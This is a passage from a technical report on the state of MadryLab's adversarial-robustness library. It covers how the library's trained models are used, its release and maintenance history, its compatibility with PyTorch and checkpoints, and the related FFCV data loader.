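Most of the clear examples of use outside the lab involve the trained models. Two are in RobustBench's README. Its sample command for testing a model with AutoAttack uses a ResNet-18 from the lab's transfer-learning paper. Another example tests the library's CIFAR-10 model, Engstrom2019Robustness, on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, which the model was never trained to resist.

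| Model | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4% |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 38.8% |
| Carmon2019Unlabeled | 31.1% |
| Rice2020Overfitting | 22.0% |

MadryLab's model does best of the three robust ones, but still classifies only about half as many images correctly as the ordinary model. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case. Anyone can repeat the test without installing the robustness library, so repeating it doesn't add to the library's download count.

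The 2025 comparison with EasyRobust is a more recent example. For that comparison, Mao and colleagues needed only a trained ResNet-50 from the transfer-learning paper, or perhaps just its published scores, not the library's training code.

Researchers who study attacks also tend to get their models from RobustBench. *Less is more*, which examines how much each part of AutoAttack contributes, uses RobustBench models to cover a range of defences under the same conditions. Studies like this count as use of RobustBench, regardless of which lab trained the models or what software it used.

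The lab also distributes the transfer-learning models directly, through a collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The collection dates from 7 July 2023, about three years after the paper. Hadi Salman uploaded 69 files in one batch and two large networks separately. The collection had one "like" in April 2025, which is weak evidence of low use because people can download the files without liking the collection and could already get some of the same models elsewhere.

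Researchers therefore probably now use the trained models more than the code. The models are easy to get without the package, and they are convenient for comparisons because other researchers have already tested them. The evidence is thin, though, because two of the examples come from one README and all of them come from benchmarking, where researchers need finished models and have little reason to train their own. Researchers in vision neuroscience or interpretability are more likely to want the library's tools for generating images, and may keep a modified copy of the code in their own projects. Stars, downloads and leaderboards would barely reflect that kind of use.

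## Whether the library is maintained and still runs

MadryLab has not released a new version of the robustness library since 1 December 2020, and the last recorded change to its code repository dates from January 2024. By mid-2024 hardly anyone was answering users' questions. By these measures the library is unmaintained, but in many cases people should still be able to run it on their own computers and load its trained models, usually with an old version of PyTorch or some editing.

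### Releases and repository changes

MadryLab published version 1.0 on 21 August 2019 and a small update about eight hours later. The table combines the package record from that day with the lab's *Releases* page on GitHub and the robustness *CHANGELOG*.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0.post1 | 21 Aug 2019 | First public versions |
| 1.1 | 1 Nov 2019 | Support for transfer learning, cyclic learning rates |
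| 1.2 | 5 July 2020 | New ImageNet models, two more datasets, faster training with lower-precision arithmetic |
| 1.2.post1 | 11 July 2020 | Restored a missing class for grouping ImageNet labels |
| 1.2.1 | 6 Aug 2020 | BREEDS datasets |
| 1.2.1.post1 | 12 Aug 2020 | Small fixes to BREEDS |
| 1.2.1.post2 | 1 Dec 2020 | SqueezeNet networks, a fix for PyTorch 1.7 |

Version 1.2 matters most to anyone repeating an older experiment. It changed how L2 attacks choose their random starting point and fixed a bug that kept an interrupted training run from restoring its optimizer and learning-rate schedule. It also renamed several command-line options. For example, `--weight_decay` became `--weight-decay`, and `--custom-eps-multiplier` replaced the option for gradually raising the perturbation budget. A command copied from a 2019 project may fail on the newest release, or run but give slightly different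 results.

The lab kept editing the repository after the last release. For instance, the README lists a project from October 2021. But `pip install robustness` still installs the code from December 2020.

Ecosyste.ms counts 113 commits by 13 people and dates the last push to 11 January 2024. An automated check on 9 May 2026 for OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness as a prior for learned representations* found the same date. The date alone is weak evidence that anyone was still repairing the library in 2024, because a push can be as small as a corrected typo and can go to a side branch that few people use.

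MadryLab hasn't archived the library on GitHub, which would make it read-only and add a label to warn visitors. In August 2026 the library was still one of six projects featured on the lab's GitHub page, with the ordinary label "Public". In a copy of the README that dates from October 2021 or later, MadryLab promises to update the list of pretrained models and gives no notice that support has ended. A newcomer could easily take the library for a current project.

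### Answers to users

In February 2021 a user asked why the library's version of VGG, an older type of image network, differed from the standard one. The developers replied the same day, explained where their version came from and invited more questions.

Three years later, the project was much less active. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / MadryLab / robustness issue stats* covers it up to June 2024. Users had opened 71 issues (bug reports and questions) over the library's lifetime, with an average of 2.13 comments each. In the last year covered, they opened four, which received two comments in total. One person proposed a code change, but nobody commented on it and the lab didn't merge it. The page listed no active maintainers.

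The same figures include an average closing time of about four hours for that year's issues, but this is very weak evidence that the maintainers respond quickly. There were only four issues in all, the average covers only those that were closed, and people can close their own issues after solving the problem themselves.

### Releases of the other toolkits

ART is much better maintained. As of June 2026, its latest version was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025 according to pepy.tech. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats* lists 135 proposed changes in the year to July 2025, of which ART's maintainers merged 61. Automated accounts opened 101 of the 135, so the total exaggerates how many people were contributing, but maintainers were still reviewing and merging changes.

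PyPI (2025) lists RobustBench 1.1, released on 9 March 2025, and 1.1.1, released on 11 April 2025, which was still the latest version a year later. People normally install AutoAttack from its repository, so the date of its last change is more useful than a version number. GitHub's *adversarial-robustness* topic page gives that date as 16 May 2024. Foolbox had no new releases between 2025 and June 2026, and by May 2026 CleverHans's code had not changed for about two years.

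These tools therefore often go a year or two without a release, but the robustness library has gone six years, far longer than ART or RobustBench. A lack of updates also matters more for a training library like robustness than for AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard test, so leaving its code unchanged helps keep old and new scores comparable. A training library gets no similar benefit, and it relies on many more parts of PyTorch, any of which can change.

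### Compatibility with PyTorch

The library depends on PyTorch and on torchvision, a companion package of image datasets and network designs. Both have changed a great deal since 2020. PyTorch 1.7, released on 27 October 2020 (PyTorch, 2020), was already incompatible with the library, and the lab released a fix five weeks later in what became the library's final version.

The release notes describe this as a fix, but the changelog calls it "(Preliminary) Torch 1.7 support". Neither document mentions a later version of PyTorch, so 1.7 is the newest version for which the lab has announced support. The library may well run on some later versions, but users have to test this themselves.

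A change to torchvision shows how code from this period can break. Many projects imported `load_state_dict_from_url`, a function that downloads trained weights, from the file `torchvision.models.utils`. A programmer named Rangel tried this with PyTorch 1.10.0 and torchvision 0.11.1 and got an error because the file no longer existed. The old file, which survives in Gemfury's *edgify / torchvision*, only imported the function from PyTorch. Rangel fixed the error by changing one line to import the function directly from `torch.hub`.

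The robustness library's release notes end before torchvision 0.11.1 came out, so they don't cover this error. A user can search the installed package for `torchvision.models.utils` before running the library. If that string appears, Rangel's edit should fix the error, though others may follow.

According to the MadryLab README, the library also needs a copy of PyTorch that supports CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its graphics cards. It therefore will not run on current Macs, or any other computer without an NVIDIA card, unless the user changes the code.

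A successful installation is weak evidence that the library will run. The package record for MadryLab's first release describes it as beta software for Python 3.5 and 3.6, both now unsupported. But the record doesn't make those versions a requirement, so `pip` should not reject a newer Python. It also doesn't list PyTorch as a dependency. A user could therefore install that release without an error and discover an incompatibility only when importing it.

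### Opening the old checkpoints

The lab saved its pretrained models with PyTorch 1.1.0 and version 0.2.9 of dill, a package for storing Python objects in files. The models may not load with later versions, because a checkpoint can contain Python objects as well as weights. Python usually saves objects by pickling them, which stores instructions for rebuilding them, often including the names of their classes. If a later version of a package has moved or renamed a class, Python can't rebuild the object. Dill can pickle more kinds of objects, so a file saved with it can depend on more software.

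Pickled files are also a security risk because loading one can run any code. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting restricts loading to weights and excludes complex pickled objects, according to its *model zoo* documentation. Ordinary calls to PyTorch's loading function have used this setting by default since version 2.6. A file of plain weights still loads, but one with other objects may not unless the user turns the setting off, which is reasonable only if the file comes from a trusted source. How much this affects a given MadryLab checkpoint depends on what the file contains and how the user's code opens it.

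BenjoCowley reports in *Link to code is broken* that the lab's transfer-learning models on Hugging Face have a broken link to their code on Microsoft's GitHub account. The weights are still useful without that code, but the original experiments are harder to repeat.

### Four ways to run it

The surest way to avoid compatibility problems is to recreate the software of the time in a separate environment. The instructions by utrerf in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, a project from outside the lab, are to install the robustness library with `pip` and then add PyTorch 1.2.0, torchvision 0.4.0 and CUDA 10.0. The main drawback is that old software may not run on newer graphics cards. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre card from 2020, needs CUDA 11, so this combination won't work on it. For a card of that generation, the better choice is PyTorch 1.7, which came with CUDA 11, together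 with the library's final release. Newer cards may need a version of CUDA that PyTorch 1.7 can't use.

Another option is to install the current code from MadryLab's repository, which includes any changes the lab made after December 2020. This is easy to try. But the code has the same version number as the last release, so anyone publishing results should record the exact commit they used.

Some people use someone else's modified fork, and at least one online demo installs a personal fork instead of the official package. The user then depends on a stranger's edits, and a fork isn't necessarily newer than the original. For example, the MIT-AI-Accelerator copy of MadryLab's repository has only 47 commits, against 113 in the original, so it is probably an older snapshot.

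The remaining option is to extract the weights from a checkpoint and load them into an ordinary PyTorch network. The lab's sample code reads them from the checkpoint's `model` entry. Because the library saves a network inside its attack wrapper, the user has to remove the wrapper's prefixes from the weight names and normalise the input images, which the wrapper would otherwise do. The user only has to extract the weights once, in an old environment, and save them to a new file that current software can read. The user keeps the trained model but loses the library's attacks and image-generation tools.

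The network's design must also match the weights exactly, and sharing an architecture name doesn't guarantee this. For example, the library's VGG for CIFAR-10 normalises the signal after every convolution and ends in a single layer that turns 512 numbers into ten class scores. The standard VGG that the user in the 2021 question had downloaded lacks that normalisation and ends in three much larger layers, so weights from one can't be loaded into the other. Someone who only wants a robust classifier can avoid these problems by getting one from RobustBench.

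### FFCV

Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Hadi Salman, three of the robustness library's authors, later wrote FFCV with Guillaume Leclerc, Sung Min Park and Aleksander Madry. FFCV speeds up training by loading data faster. It can replace the robustness library's data loading and includes code for ordinary training, but it has no adversarial attacks.

FFCV addresses the problem that graphics cards often sit idle. Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023), in *FFCV*, timed PyTorch's example program for ImageNet on a rented machine with eight A100 cards. Reading the whole dataset took 75 seconds. Reading it and preparing the images (decompressing, cropping, flipping and normalising them) took 1,200 seconds. Adding training barely changed the total, so the cards were waiting for images most of the time. When they reused the same data over and over, so that there was nothing to load, training ran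 up to 30 times faster, enough to cut a pass through ImageNet from 20 minutes to about 40 seconds.

FFCV starts by converting the dataset into a single file in its own format, with the extension `.beton`. PyTorch's default is to keep every image in a separate file, which is easy to browse but slow to read. A `.beton` file has four parts:

- a header with the number of examples and the kinds of data in each;
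- a table of small facts about each example, such as an image's resolution, with pointers to its contents;
- the contents themselves, in pages of 8 megabytes by default;
- a record of which parts of the storage are in use.

The pages let a program read data in large blocks, and the table lets it pick out particular examples without reading the rest.

During training, FFCV reads the file differently depending on the machine. If the dataset fits in memory, the operating system keeps it there after the first pass, and several training runs can share it. If it doesn't fit, FFCV loads pages before the training program needs them, which is possible because it has already set the random order for the next pass. For slow or networked disks, it can also draw each batch from a limited set of pages in memory, which makes the order a little less random but greatly reduces the number of separate reads.

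The images then go through the preparation steps. FFCV groups consecutive steps that a tool called Numba can compile, and turns each group into a single piece of fast machine code. Python normally runs only one thread at a time, but the compiled code is exempt from this limit, so many threads can work on the same batch. They can also copy data to the graphics card while it is still training on the previous batch.

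With FFCV, Leclerc and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 75% accuracy in 20 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. Some of the speed came from several known training shortcuts, such as starting with smaller images and enlarging them later, rather than from FFCV's data loading. Leclerc, Ilyas and Engstrom's front page for the project, *Fast Forward Computer Vision*, advertises training an ImageNet model on one GPU in 35 minutes, for 98 cents of rented computing. The headline doesn't give the model's architecture or accuracy, so this result can't be compared with the eight-GPU one.

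Adversarial training would probably benefit less. Seven-step PGD makes the graphics cards do roughly eight times as much work per image, which would raise the ideal 40 seconds to about 320. The standard loader would still take 1,200 seconds to prepare the images, so as a rough estimate, removing that delay could make training almost four times faster on the same machine, rather than 30 times. The user would have to supply the attack. Anyone combining FFCV with the robustness library's wrapper would also need to leave out FFCV's normalisation step, or the images would be normalised twice.

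FFCV is newer than the robustness library, but it has also had little recent activity. Its last push was on 16 June 2024, five months after the library's, and it had 118 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *FFCV* record from May 2025. The last push to FFCV's separate ImageNet training code was in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ffcv-imagenet*. The installation instructions from Leclerc and colleagues use Python 3.9 and CUDA 11.3, so users who switch to FFCV would still have to manage old software.

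### The lab's later tools

Most of the lab's other featured GitHub projects are about explaining what a model does. Several concern data attribution, or tracing a model's output back to the data that influenced it. Datamodels use the list of examples in a network's training set to predict how the network will respond to a given input. Fitting one requires results from many networks trained on different selections of the data, so fast training helps a great deal. TRAK is a faster attribution method for PyTorch networks. ContextCite applies a similar idea to language models, tracing a generated statement back to its source passages in the prompt.

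The lab also features ModelDiff, which compares learning algorithms, and a project that breaks a prediction down into contributions from parts of the network. The robustness library is the only one of the six featured projects whose description mentions adversarial robustness. The other five serve different purposes and don't replace it, so a user who needs to train a network against PGD would still have to use the old library or another toolkit.
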